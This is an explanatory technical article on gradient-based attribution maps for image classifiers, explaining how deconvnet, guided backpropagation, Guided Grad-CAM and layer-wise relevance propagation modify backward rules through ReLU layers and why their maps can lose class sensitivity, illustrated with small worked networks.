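# Modified backward rules for ReLU and other nonlinear layers in attribution maps, and why they are brittle

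## How a gradient becomes an attribution map

An attribution map is an array the size of a neural network's input. It gives each input element (a pixel in an image, a word or word piece in a text) a score for its part in one of the network's outputs. Laid over a photograph as a heatmap, it should show which parts of the photograph led a classifier to choose the label "gazelle" over other labels. Many methods produce such a map by passing a signal backward through the network, layer by layer, from the output to the input. The simplest method passes the true derivative. Others use modified backward rules, which replace the derivative of certain layers, above all the ReLU layers described below, with a formula chosen by hand. The resulting maps often look much cleaner than those made with the true derivative, but many of them are unreliable.

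### The network and its logits

A layered network alternates linear and nonlinear layers. A linear layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, which are numbers that training adjusts, and adds constants called biases. A nonlinear layer then applies a fixed function to each number separately. In most of the networks relevant here, this function is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. A unit is active when the input to its ReLU is positive.

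The last linear layer gives one raw score per class, the logit, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. Explanations usually start from the logit. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) generated images that maximise a class's logit rather than its probability, because the probability can also rise when the logits of other classes fall. They tried maximising the probability too, but the images were less distinct. Starting from the logit is still the convention, and Sarpong and Commey (2026) follow it for networks with many classes in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*.

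In image networks, most linear layers are convolutions. A convolution slides a small grid of weights, often 3×3, over the image and computes the same weighted sum at every position. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* that this is a matrix multiplication once the image patches are arranged as columns. The derivation below therefore covers convolutions too. A max-pooling layer shrinks its input by keeping only the largest value in each small window.

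Most of the experiments use the same dataset and networks. The dataset, ImageNet, is a collection of labelled photographs, which numbered 14,197,122 by August 2014 according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014). Networks usually train on the challenge's subset of 1000 classes and over a million images. *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014) describes VGG-16, a network built for that challenge. It has 13 convolutional layers, five max-pooling layers and three fully connected layers, in which every output depends on every input. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) describes ResNet-50, which is 50 layers deep and has a single max-pooling layer. Its shortcut connections add the input of a block of layers to the block's output.

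### The chain rule through ReLU layers

Take a network with two hidden layers and an input x:

z₁ = W₁x + b₁, a₁ = ReLU(z₁)

z₂ = W₂a₁ + b₂, a₂ = ReLU(z₂)

S = w·a₂ + b

S is the logit of one chosen class and w holds that class's weights in the last layer. The gradient of S with respect to x is the list of its partial derivatives, one per input element, each giving the rate at which S changes when that element alone changes slightly. The chain rule builds this list from the output end. At a₂ the derivative is simply w. The derivative of a ReLU is 1 where the unit was active and 0 where it was not, so the step from a₂ back to z₂ multiplies w by a diagonal matrix D₂ of ones and zeros, the ReLU mask. The step from z₂ back to a₁ multiplies by the transpose of W₂. Two more steps of the same kind reach the input:

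∂S/∂x = W₁ᵀ D₁ W₂ᵀ D₂ w

The product is evaluated from right to left, and each further layer adds another transposed weight matrix and mask. The biases affect the gradient only by helping to determine which units are active. The vector passed back from w to the input is the backward signal, and a layer's backward rule is the formula that turns the signal at its output into the signal at its input.

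A small network without biases shows what the mask does:

h₁ = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), h₃ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

S = 3h₁ + 5h₂ − h₃

For the input (2, 1), the hidden values are 3, 0 and 3, and S is 6. The backward signal arrives at the hidden units as (3, 5, −1). Since h₂ was inactive, the mask sets the 5 to 0, leaving (3, 0, −1). Multiplying by the first layer's weights gives 3·2 − 1·1 = 5 for x₁ and 3·(−1) − 1·1 = −4 for x₂, so the gradient is (5, −4).

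The true ReLU derivative, called the forward gate from here on, depends only on the forward pass. It let the −1 through even though that number is negative, and it blocked the 5, the largest weight in the layer. As long as no unit switches on or off, the masks stay the same and the network is a linear function of its input with a constant gradient, but the gradient jumps when a unit switches.

The gradient can also miss the effect of inputs that turn a unit off. *Not Just a Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a network with one hidden unit. The unit is active when both inputs are 0, giving an output of 0.5, and inactive when both are −1, giving an output of 0.1. At −1 the gradient is zero for both inputs, although lowering them together caused the drop in output.

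The other layers also have true backward rules, which Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman wrote out. A convolution sends its signal back through the same grid of weights, flipped. A max-pooling layer sends the whole signal to the position that held the largest value and nothing to the others. If a 2×2 window held 1, 7, 3 and 2, the forward pass kept the 7, and a backward signal of 0.4 becomes 0, 0.4, 0 and 0. Each max-pooling layer therefore adds information about where the strong responses were to the backward signal. VGG-16 has five such layers and ResNet-50 has one.

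### The gradient map and gradient times input

Simonyan and colleagues justify their gradient map by analogy with a linear model. If the score were S = w·x + b, the size of each weight would show how much the corresponding pixel matters. A deep network is not linear, but near a given image x₀ its score can be approximated by a first-order Taylor expansion, whose weights are the gradient at x₀. Computing this gradient takes one backward pass. In a colour image, each pixel has three derivatives, one each for red, green and blue, and the map shows the largest of their absolute values.

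They also used the maps to locate objects in the 2013 ImageNet localisation contest. They took the pixels with the highest map values as samples of the object and those with the lowest as samples of the background, used a colour segmentation algorithm to classify the remaining pixels, and drew a box around the result. The error was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, which, unlike their network, had been trained on object positions. It was still lower than the 50.0% error of their entry from the year before, which did use object positions. This is decent evidence that large gradients cluster around the object, though the colour segmentation also contributed to the result.

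The gradient at a pixel measures how the score responds to a small change in that pixel, not how much of the score the pixel's present value accounts for. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) is therefore imprecise when it explains a pixel with a large gradient as one the network is "looking at". *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difference with two investments, x₁ and x₂, that grow to a capital of 1.05x₁ + 10x₂. The derivatives are 1.05 and 10, so the next dollar should go into the second. But an investor who put 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second ends up with 105,000 from the first and 10,000 from the second. Ranking the investments by their derivatives would reverse the order of their contributions to the capital.

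To answer this second question, gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the value of its input element. Shrikumar and colleagues describe the result as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were set to zero. In the small network above, it gives 5·2 = 10 for x₁ and −4·1 = −4 for x₂, which add up to the logit of 6. The products always sum to the logit in a ReLU network without biases, but generally don't when there are biases.

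*SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) describes two side effects of multiplying the gradient by the input image. The product looks sharper, but some of that sharpness may come from the image, because an edge in the image can appear in the product even where the gradient has none. And if black pixels have the value zero, the product is zero there too, so the map can never highlight a black ball on a white background, even when the classifier recognises it correctly.

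Displaying even a plain gradient map involves decisions. Taking absolute values discards the difference between evidence for a class and evidence against it, but Smilkov and colleagues found that it gave clearer maps for ImageNet photographs, perhaps because a dark ball on a bright background and a bright ball on a dark background produce gradients of opposite sign. Smilkov and colleagues also cap the values at about the 99th percentile, because a few extreme pixels can otherwise leave the rest of the map almost black.

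The raw gradient map of an image network usually looks grainy. Bright dots lie scattered over both the object and the background, and Smilkov and colleagues call the map's match with regions a person would pick out "rough at best". Ancona and colleagues saw the same high-frequency noise in Inception V3, another ImageNet network, for every gradient-based method they tried. More recently, *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) also reports noisy, diffuse maps for normally trained models. Smilkov and colleagues left open whether the grain reflects something real in the network or only a weakness of the method, and *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still treats the question as open. Grainy maps are hard to read whatever the cause, which gave people a reason to modify the backward pass.

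### A derivative and a chosen rule

The gradient can also be written as a sum over paths. Each path runs from one input element through one unit per layer to the logit, and contributes the product of the weights and the nonlinearities' derivatives along the way. Ancona and colleagues define a modified chain rule that keeps the paths and weights but replaces the derivative f′(z) of each nonlinearity with some other function g(z). This is easy to implement. Their TensorFlow example registers a replacement gradient in five lines of code, after which the ordinary gradient command returns the modified quantity. Deconvnet and guided backpropagation, the earliest well-known rules of this kind, depart further from the derivative by blocking a backward signal according to its own sign.

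The network determines its derivative, and anyone can check the value by changing an input slightly. Raising x₁ from 2 to 2.01 in the small network raises S from 6 to 6.05, as a derivative of 5 predicts. This test can't confirm the output of a modified rule, because that output is not the rate of change of the logit. The rule needs some other justification, and for several well-known rules the main one at first was that the maps looked right.

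The gradient is also the same for any two networks that compute the same function, even if their layers differ. Sarpong and Commey list this property, called implementation invariance, among the standard requirements. A modified rule that acts on individual layers can lose it. For example, the function S = x has derivative 1 everywhere, and it can also be written as S = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x). At x = −2, only the second unit is active, and the chain rule still gives (−1)·(−1) = 1. A rule that drops negative signals at ReLU layers gives 0 there.

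The derivative is the correct answer to a narrow question, but that doesn't make it the right explanation. In both the investment example and the case of the inactive unit, a reader probably wanted the answer to a different question.

### Two opposite ways to fail

A map can change substantially when the model's output barely changes. In the small network, moving the input from (1, 0.99) to (1, 1.01) changes the logit only from 1.04 to 1.01, but it switches h₂ on, and the gradient goes from (5, −4) to (0, 1). Smilkov and colleagues found the same thing in an ImageNet classifier. They added a faint random pattern to one image in small steps and tracked the derivatives at a single pixel. The final image looked the same as the first to a human eye, and the network classified every image along the way correctly, yet the derivatives for red, green and blue changed considerably. The gradient was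 correct at each step, but it failed as an explanation of a prediction that did not change.

A map can also stay the same when the network's behaviour changes. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) describes a test that replaces a trained network's weights with random ones, from the top layer down, until no learned weights remain. The gradient map changed, but the guided backpropagation map did not, even though the network could no longer classify anything. *Don't Get Me Wrong* (2022), which applies such tests to time-series networks, also warns that maps may remain stable while accuracy drops.

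Passing a test for one kind of failure doesn't rule out the other. A map that showed the same oval for every image and every network would never change without cause, but it would be worthless. Pure random noise would change with every new set of weights.

### Measuring whether two maps agree

Both kinds of test need a number for how alike two maps are. Cosine similarity treats each map as one long list of numbers, p and q, and computes

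cos(p, q) = p·q / (‖p‖ ‖q‖)

where p·q is the sum of the products of matching elements and ‖p‖ is the length of p, the square root of the sum of its squares. The value is 1 when the lists are proportional, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are exactly opposed. Overall brightness has no effect on it. It works for a backward signal at any layer as well as for a finished map. Signs matter a great deal, however: two unrelated maps of Gaussian noise have a cosine near 0, but after taking absolute values it rises to about 0.64, simply because all the numbers are now positive.

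SSIM, the structural similarity index that Zhou Wang and colleagues published in 2004, compares images in small windows and averages the results. For a window with means m₁ and m₂, variances v₁ and v₂, and covariance k between the two images, it is

SSIM = (2m₁m₂ + C₁)(2k + C₂) / ((m₁² + m₂² + C₁)(v₁ + v₂ + C₂))

C₁ and C₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero. Identical images score 1. The first factors in the numerator and denominator compare brightness, and the second factors compare contrast and pattern, so SSIM responds to local structure, unlike cosine similarity. The threshold for calling two maps similar is a convention. *Evaluating the overall sensitivity of saliency-based explanation methods* (2023) sets it at 0.99, based on how people perceive differences between images. A low score is harder to interpret. When two maps are unrelated noise, the covariance k is close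 to zero, which lowers the score. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) proves that uncorrelated noise is enough to minimise the expected SSIM, so a map can score as "changed" largely because it is grainy.

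## Deconvnet and guided backpropagation, 2013–2014

Researchers developed deconvnet and guided backpropagation to see what individual units in an image network respond to. They had at most a side interest in explaining why a classifier preferred one label to another. A rule that works for the first purpose can fail for the second.

### Deconvnet

The first layer of an image network is easy to inspect because its weights apply directly to pixels and look like small image patches. Weights in higher layers can't be viewed this way because they apply to the outputs of other units. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, attached a deconvnet (deconvolutional network) to each layer to find which pattern in an image had caused a given activation. The deconvnet runs the layer's operations in reverse. Deconvnets were first used to learn features without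 labels, but this one reuses the trained network's weights and learns nothing itself.

The procedure starts with an ordinary forward pass. The user then picks one activation, sets all others in its layer to zero, and repeats three steps until the signal reaches the pixels:

1. Unpool. The forward pass has recorded the position of the largest value in each max-pooling window. These records are the "switches", and the backward pass puts the signal at the recorded position.
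2. Rectify. A ReLU acts on the backward signal itself and turns its negative values into zero.
3. Filter. The signal passes through the layer's own convolution weights, flipped.

Simonyan and colleagues soon pointed out that the deconvnet's unpooling and filtering steps match backpropagation through max-pooling and convolution. Only the rectifying step differs.

Zeiler and Fergus briefly justified that step. They argued that activations after a ReLU are never negative, so a valid reconstruction of them shouldn't be negative either. This makes sense if the backward signal is a reconstruction of the activations. But the method is nearly identical to computing the gradient, which suggests that the signal is closer to a measure of influence, and influence can be negative.

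The pictures were still informative. For each feature map (the grid of outputs that one set of convolution weights produces), Zeiler and Fergus projected the nine strongest activations in the ImageNet validation set back to pixels. Layer 2 responded to corners and colour edges, layer 3 to textures such as mesh, layer 4 to dog faces and birds' legs, and layer 5 to whole objects in varying poses. For one layer 5 feature map, the nine image patches had little in common, but the projections highlighted the grass in the background.

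Zeiler and Fergus also used the deconvnet pictures to improve AlexNet, the network Krizhevsky and colleagues had built for the 2012 ImageNet challenge. Its first-layer filters covered very high and very low frequencies but little in between, and the second-layer projections showed artifacts from the large step of the first convolution. Zeiler and Fergus shrank the first-layer filters from 11×11 to 7×7 and reduced the step from 4 pixels to 2. The top-5 error, the share of images whose true label is not among the five highest-scoring classes, fell from 18.1% in their replication of AlexNet to 16.5%. However, the problems they fixed were visible in the two lowest layers, and the first layer's filters can be viewed directly, without a deconvnet.

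To check the deconvnet's projections from higher layers, Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across an image and recorded the activity of the strongest feature map in layer 5. The activity dropped sharply when the square covered the region shown in the projection. This confirms the pattern's location, but not its finer detail or whether a different unit would have produced a different picture. The experiment also showed that the strongest feature isn't always what the classifier relies on most. In a photograph of a car, the strongest feature responded to text on the car, while the classifier's output depended most on the wheel.

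### Guided backpropagation

Guided backpropagation was a by-product of work on network design. In *Striving for Simplicity*, Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) asked whether image networks need max-pooling, and replaced the pooling layers with stride-2 convolutions. Their ImageNet network had about a sixth as many parameters as AlexNet and misclassified 41.2% of validation images, compared with 40.7% for AlexNet.

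Springenberg and colleagues first tried deconvnet to see what this network had learned. Without max-pooling there are no switches, so the backward pass needed no input image. This worked for the first three layers, where each unit yielded a clear pattern, but higher layers produced no sharp, recognisable structure. They attributed this to the greater invariance of higher units. A single picture can show the roughly one pattern that a lower unit responds to, but a higher unit responds to many different patterns, and without an input image nothing selects among them.

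Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) explained in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* why deconvnet maps can fail to reflect the particular image. The convolution steps use fixed weights, and the rectifying step depends only on the backward signal, so the image affects the map only through the starting value and the pooling switches. If the network has no pooling layers, the same starting signal gives the same map for every image, and that map shows at best average features of the class.

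Springenberg and colleagues solved the problem by restoring the forward gate. Guided backpropagation passes the signal through a ReLU only if the unit was active in the forward pass and the signal is positive. The pattern of active units then ties the map to the image, as the switches did in deconvnet. To give deconvnet its switches for a comparison, they replaced the larger strides in the trained network with 2×2 max-pooling. Guided backpropagation worked equally well with and without the switches, while deconvnet failed completely without them. Since this network had not been trained with pooling, they repeated the comparison on one that had, and guided backpropagation again gave cleaner pictures. They judged the pictures by eye, treating sharper ones as better, and did not measure whether the sharper pictures were also more faithful to the unit.

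### The three ReLU rules

A ReLU receives an input z in the forward pass and a signal s at its output in the backward pass. The gradient passes s back only if z is positive. Deconvnet passes s back only if s is positive, regardless of z. Guided backpropagation requires both to be positive.

| Rule | Signal passed down | z = 3, s = 2 | z = 3, s = −2 | z = −3, s = 2 | z = −3, s = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
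| Gradient | s if z > 0, else 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Deconvnet | s if s > 0, else 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Guided backpropagation | s if z > 0 and s > 0, else 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Guided backpropagation is easy to add to an existing network because it changes the backward rule only for ReLU layers. However, software that changes only the ReLU modules leaves any other nonlinearity with its true derivative.

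### The case for dropping negative signals

Springenberg and colleagues discard negative signals in guided backpropagation because these belong to units that decrease the activation being visualised. Suppose we want a picture of what excites a unit that detects dog faces. Some lower units increase its activation, and others, perhaps one that responds to wheel spokes, decrease it. The gradient adds both influences at the same pixels, where they partly cancel, and the result can be hard to interpret. A pixel can even get a high score because it suppresses a unit that would have suppressed the dog-face unit. That influence is real, but few people would call the pixel part of a dog's face. Guided backpropagation keeps only the signal through units that were active in this image and whose signal from the layers above, after the same filtering there, is positive. This is a reasonable selection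 if the question is which parts of the image excited the unit.

Another possible advantage of the backward gate, according to Samek and colleagues, is that it is a continuous function of the signal. The forward gate has jumps that make the gradient strongly local, so they expect the backward gate to capture more of the object as a whole. But they point out that deconvnet discards negative evidence and never normalises its signal, so no formula connects the scores in the map to the classifier's output.

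The argument for dropping negative signals is much weaker for explaining a classification. Labeling a photograph "cat" or "dog" depends on evidence for and against each label. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, note that both deconvnet and guided backpropagation can fail to highlight inputs that count against an output. A small example shows that the loss is not limited to these inputs.

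### Two classes with the same map

Take a network with two inputs, three hidden units, two classes and no biases:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(2x₁ − 2x₂), h₃ = ReLU(−x₁ + x₂)

A = h₁ + h₂ − h₃

B = 2h₁ − h₂ − 3h₃

For the input (1, 2), the ReLUs receive 3, −2 and 1, so h₂ is inactive. The logits are 3 − 1 = 2 for class A and 6 − 3 = 3 for class B. When the backward signal reaches the hidden layer, it equals the output weights of the chosen class, (1, 1, −1) for A and (2, −1, −3) for B. Each rule then filters this signal and passes what remains back through the first layer's weights.

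| Rule | A: signal after the ReLUs | A: map | B: signal after the ReLUs | B: map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (1, 0, −1) | (2, 0) | (2, 0, −3) | (5, −1) |
| Deconvnet | (1, 1, 0) | (3, −1) | (2, 0, 0) | (2, 2) |
| Guided backpropagation | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 1) | (2, 0, 0) | (2, 2) |

The two guided backpropagation maps are proportional, so their cosine similarity is 1 and their heatmaps are identical when each is scaled to its own maximum.

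The missing difference comes from h₃, which is active and has a weight of −1 for A and −3 for B. In the gradient, it adds −1·(−1, 1) = (1, −1) to the map for A and −3·(−1, 1) = (3, −3) to the map for B. Guided backpropagation drops both terms because the signals −1 and −3 are negative. This leaves only the contribution of h₁, which points in the direction (1, 1) for both classes. Any other class with a positive weight on h₁ and a negative weight on h₃ would get the same map.

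The dropped term also contained evidence for B. Raising x₁ lowers h₃, and lowering h₃ raises B, which accounts for 3 of the 5 in the gradient for x₁. Guided backpropagation also gets the sign wrong for x₂, giving it a score of 2 even though a small increase in x₂ lowers B. The method therefore differs from deleting the negative pixels of a finished gradient map, which would have given (5, 0) for B.

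Deconvnet's maps for the two classes differ here because of h₂, even though h₂ was inactive and contributed nothing to either logit. The backward gate passes class A's positive weight on h₂ and blocks class B's negative one. Since this network has no pooling layer, deconvnet would also give (3, −1) for class A at every other input.

The example shows only that the class difference can vanish. If one of the classes had a positive weight on h₃, the guided backpropagation maps would differ. A real network has thousands of hidden units, and two classes will rarely have weights of the same sign on all of them, so the similarity of real maps has to be checked by experiment.

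### Early signs of weak class sensitivity

In *Salient deconvolutional networks* (2016), Mahendran and Vedaldi tested how much the pictures produced by a backward pass depend on the neuron it starts from. They treated the gradient, deconvnet and a combination of the two, DeSaliNet, as different ways of reversing the same network. DeSaliNet applies both gates at each ReLU, as guided backpropagation does. They passed an image through AlexNet and kept the resulting ReLU masks and pooling switches fixed. Then they changed only the starting point of the backward pass, from the most active neuron in a layer to a random neuron, and then to a random positive mixture of all neurons. The pictures barely changed, especially when the pass began in the deeper layers.

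By this account, the picture depends mostly on the masks and switches and little on the chosen neuron. Mahendran and Vedaldi concluded that the methods characterise individual neurons poorly. Zeiler and Fergus had selected images that strongly excited each unit, so their pictures could look specific to the unit because of that selection.

The plain gradient hardly changed either, so the backward gate can't be the only cause of weak class sensitivity. But Mahendran and Vedaldi compared these pictures by eye, so they could have missed differences that a numerical comparison would detect.

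They also measured how much information about the image the masks and switches retain, by training separate networks to reconstruct the image from a network's output together with the masks, the switches, or both. Reconstruction error with both was 15% lower than with the switches alone and 46% lower than with the masks alone. A backward pass that uses them therefore has plenty of information for reconstructing the input, and *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (2018) later argued mathematically that deconvnet and guided backpropagation partly do this.

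Mahendran and Vedaldi traced the sharp edges to the backward gate. They tried eight combinations of ReLU and pooling rules, and object edges appeared only when the backward pass included this extra ReLU. With both the forward and backward gates, the image was still recognisable after they discarded the pooling switches and sent each signal to the centre of its pooling window. They considered this image arguably crisper than the one deconvnet produced with switches.

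The sharper maps were no better at finding objects. Mahendran and Vedaldi fed each map to a colour segmentation algorithm and measured the percentage of pixels it labelled correctly on 4,276 ImageNet photographs with hand-marked foregrounds. With AlexNet, the gradient scored 82.8%, DeSaliNet 82.3% and deconvnet 75.9%. A fixed blob used in place of the map scored 79.0%. They suspect that the segmentation algorithm works better with diffuse maps, which would put DeSaliNet at a disadvantage. Both the gradient and DeSaliNet still clearly locate the foreground object, though their maps hardly change with the class neuron the user selects.

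Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, argue that similar maps for different classes should not be surprising. An ImageNet classifier learns to identify one object per image. It detects all important features in the same way whatever the class, and only the last linear layer combines them into separate scores. They therefore think it is slightly too much to ask that a map for such a network single out one of several objects. This is a fair explanation of why maps may overlap, but the last layer also determines which class scores highest. A map that loses the differences between that layer's weights can't explain why the network chose one class over another.

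### Guided Grad-CAM

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, tried to supply the missing class information from another source. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, they found that the guided backpropagation maps for "tiger cat" and "boxer" looked nearly the same. Their own method, Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping), stops the backward pass at the last convolutional layer. With Aₖ for the k-th feature map of that layer and S for the chosen logit, it computes

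αₖ = average of ∂S/∂Aₖ over all positions

L = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAₖ)

Each weight αₖ measures how strongly the class score depends on one feature map. The sum L is large where feature maps that favour the class are active. Since αₖ comes from the true gradient, it can be negative, so features that lower the class score can offset those that raise it before the final ReLU sets negative totals to zero. The resulting map changes visibly with the class, but it is coarse, with only 14×14 positions in VGG-16.

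Guided Grad-CAM enlarges the Grad-CAM map to the size of the image and multiplies it, pixel by pixel, with the guided backpropagation map. In a photograph of a dog and a cat, the product for "tiger cat" shows the cat's stripes and ears in fine detail and leaves out the dog.

Selvaraju and colleagues tested the effect on 43 online workers, using photographs that each contained two labelled categories. The workers had to name the category each map depicted. They were right in 44.44% of cases with guided backpropagation, 53.33% with deconvnet and 61.23% with Guided Grad-CAM. Guessing would succeed about half the time, so the guided backpropagation maps gave the workers no usable information about the class. Deconvnet scored higher than guided backpropagation, though its pictures were less attractive.

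In a second study, 54 workers compared maps from VGG-16 and the less accurate AlexNet for images that both networks classified correctly. On a scale from −2 to 2, where positive ratings favour VGG-16, the average rating was 1.00 with guided backpropagation and 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM. So guided backpropagation maps differ between networks in a way people notice, although the workers may just have preferred the cleaner picture.

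Multiplying the guided backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map adds class information only at Grad-CAM's resolution, and the fine detail within the region Grad-CAM selects still comes from guided backpropagation. Selvaraju and colleagues present the cat's stripes as important for recognising a tiger cat specifically. But if guided backpropagation gives nearly the same map for every class, the stripes would also appear in an explanation of any other label that Grad-CAM places on the cat. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje make the related objection that Guided Grad-CAM inherits the limitations that come from dropping negative signals.

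Selvaraju and colleagues also compared the maps with occlusion. They masked patches of 2,510 images, measured the change in the network's score, and correlated the ranking of the patches with each map. The rank correlation was 0.168 for guided backpropagation, 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.261 for the product of the two. All three are low, and multiplying Grad-CAM by guided backpropagation raised its correlation by only 0.007.

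## Rules that share out the output score, 2015–2019

The scores in a deconvnet or guided backpropagation map have no fixed relation to the logit. From 2015 on, several groups designed backward rules that start from the logit and divide it among the units of each layer until every input element has a share. The signal passed backward, called relevance, is an amount of the output score rather than a rate of change. Later rules also tried to fix zero gradients, lost negative signals and grainy maps.

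### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. Its central requirement, called conservation, is that the relevance in every layer, from the last down to the pixels, must add up to the logit.

Conservation alone allows almost anything. A map that spreads the logit evenly over all pixels satisfies it, and so does one that gives the whole logit to the first pixel, as Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, point out. LRP therefore also needs a rule for dividing a unit's relevance among its inputs. The basic rule divides it in proportion to what each input contributed in the forward pass. If unit i has activation aᵢ and sends aᵢwᵢⱼ to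 unit j, and zⱼ is the sum of everything unit j receives, including its bias, then

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (aᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ) Rⱼ

This rule applies to linear layers. A ReLU has one input and one output, so relevance passes through it unchanged. An inactive unit has activation 0 and contributes nothing to the layer above, so it receives no relevance and no gate is needed.

In the small network from the first section, the input (2, 1) gives h₁ = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂) = 3 and h₃ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) = 3, while h₂ is inactive, so the logit is S = 3h₁ − h₃ = 6. The relevances of h₁ and h₃ are their contributions to the logit, 9 and −3. Since h₁ received 4 from x₁ and −1 from x₂, x₁ gets 4/3 of the 9, which is 12, and x₂ gets −1/3, which is −3. Since h₃ received 2 from x₁ and 1 from x₂, its −3 splits into −2 and −1. The totals are 10 for x₁ and −4 for x₂, which add up to 6. A negative score means that the input counted against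 the class.

### Why the basic rule gives gradient times input

The scores 10 and −4 are also what gradient times input gave for this network. This is true of every ReLU network without biases. Suppose each unit j in some layer has relevance Rⱼ = aⱼgⱼ, where gⱼ is the derivative of the logit with respect to aⱼ. This holds in the last hidden layer, where a unit contributes its activation times its weight. One layer down, the basic rule gives

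Rᵢ = Σⱼ (aᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ) aⱼgⱼ

If unit j is active, aⱼ equals zⱼ, so the two cancel and the term becomes aᵢwᵢⱼgⱼ. If it is inactive, aⱼ is 0 and the term disappears. The terms therefore add up to aᵢ times the sum of wᵢⱼgⱼ over the active units, and by the chain rule that sum is the derivative of the logit with respect to aᵢ. Repeating the argument down to the input gives the input times the gradient.

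This equality holds with biases as long as zⱼ includes them, but each bias absorbs or adds some relevance, which breaks conservation. The equality depends on the ReLU because LRP effectively multiplies by aⱼ/zⱼ where the gradient uses the slope of the nonlinearity. For a tanh unit with z = 2, the ratio is 0.48 and the slope is 0.07.

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, therefore count the basic rule as a gradient method rather than a modified backward rule. The numbers in its map have a clear meaning, but the map is as noisy as gradient times input. For a ReLU network, LRP needs another rule to produce a map that differs from gradient times input.

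### The alpha-beta and z-plus rules

Bach and colleagues looked for other rules because the ratios in the basic rule become huge when a unit's positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, leaving the denominator zⱼ close to zero. The epsilon rule adds a small constant ε to zⱼ, or subtracts it if zⱼ is negative. This keeps the ratios bounded, but the constant absorbs some relevance.

The alpha-beta rule avoids the problem by treating positive and negative contributions separately. In the notation of later papers, it is

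Rᵢ = Σⱼ (α · (aᵢwᵢⱼ)⁺ / zⱼ⁺ − β · (aᵢwᵢⱼ)⁻ / zⱼ⁻) Rⱼ, with α − β = 1

Here (aᵢwᵢⱼ)⁺ and (aᵢwᵢⱼ)⁻ are the positive and negative parts of a contribution, and zⱼ⁺ and zⱼ⁻ are their totals. Bach and colleagues wrote a plus sign before β and required α + β = 1, so their β has the opposite sign. The user chooses α and β to set how much negative evidence counts. With α = 2 and β = 1, the top layer of the small network gives 12 to h₁ and −6 to h₃ instead of 9 and −3.

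Setting α = 1 and β = 0 gives the z-plus rule, which ignores negative contributions altogether:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ ((aᵢwᵢⱼ)⁺ / zⱼ⁺) Rⱼ

In the small network, h₁ then receives the whole 6. Only x₁ contributed positively to h₁, so x₁ receives all of it and the map is (6, 0). This map conserves the logit, but x₂ receives 0 instead of the −4 that the basic rule assigned to it.

The z-plus rule also fails on the two-class network from the previous section, much as guided backpropagation did. For the input (1, 2), h₁ is the only unit with a positive contribution to either logit, so it receives all the relevance, 2 for class A and 3 for class B. The rule divides this relevance between x₁ and x₂ in the ratio 1 to 2, which gives proportional maps, (0.67, 1.33) and (1, 2). The basic rule gives clearly different maps, (2, 0) and (5, −2).

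Under the z-plus rule, every relevance in the map is either zero or has the same sign as the logit. Bach and colleagues had discussed another conserving rule with this property and called it unrealistic for many classification problems, because some inputs usually count against the decision.

Users can also combine rules. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* applies the epsilon rule with ε = 1 in the fully connected layer and the alpha-beta rule in the convolutional layers. The term "an LRP map" can therefore refer to maps computed in quite different ways. Montavon and colleagues objected early on that the choice among the rules was mainly heuristic, and they looked for a way to derive it.

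### Deep Taylor decomposition and Excitation Backprop

Deep Taylor decomposition, introduced by Montavon and colleagues, treats a unit's relevance as a function of that unit's inputs. It expands this function around a root point, a nearby set of input values at which the function is zero. Each input's share is its weight times the difference between its actual value and its value at the root, so the rule depends on the choice of root.

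Inputs that come out of a ReLU can't be negative, so the root shouldn't contain negative values either. Montavon and colleagues lower all inputs with positive weights toward zero in the same proportion and leave the inputs with negative weights alone. If the unit reaches zero when the lowered inputs have lost a proportion t of their value, each of them has changed by t·aᵢ and receives a share of t·aᵢwᵢⱼ, while the unchanged inputs receive zero. The result is the z-plus rule, which divides the unit's relevance among its inputs in proportion to their positive contributions. The root always exists because the derivation requires biases to be zero or negative.

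For a unit 2x₁ − x₂ with inputs (2, 1), this means lowering x₁ from 2 to 0.5. Multiplying the difference of 1.5 by the weight of 2 gives x₁ a share of 3, the unit's whole value. Other roots give other rules. If inputs may take any value, the nearest root gives shares proportional to the squared weights. For pixels, which have minimum and maximum values, Montavon and colleagues derive another rule.

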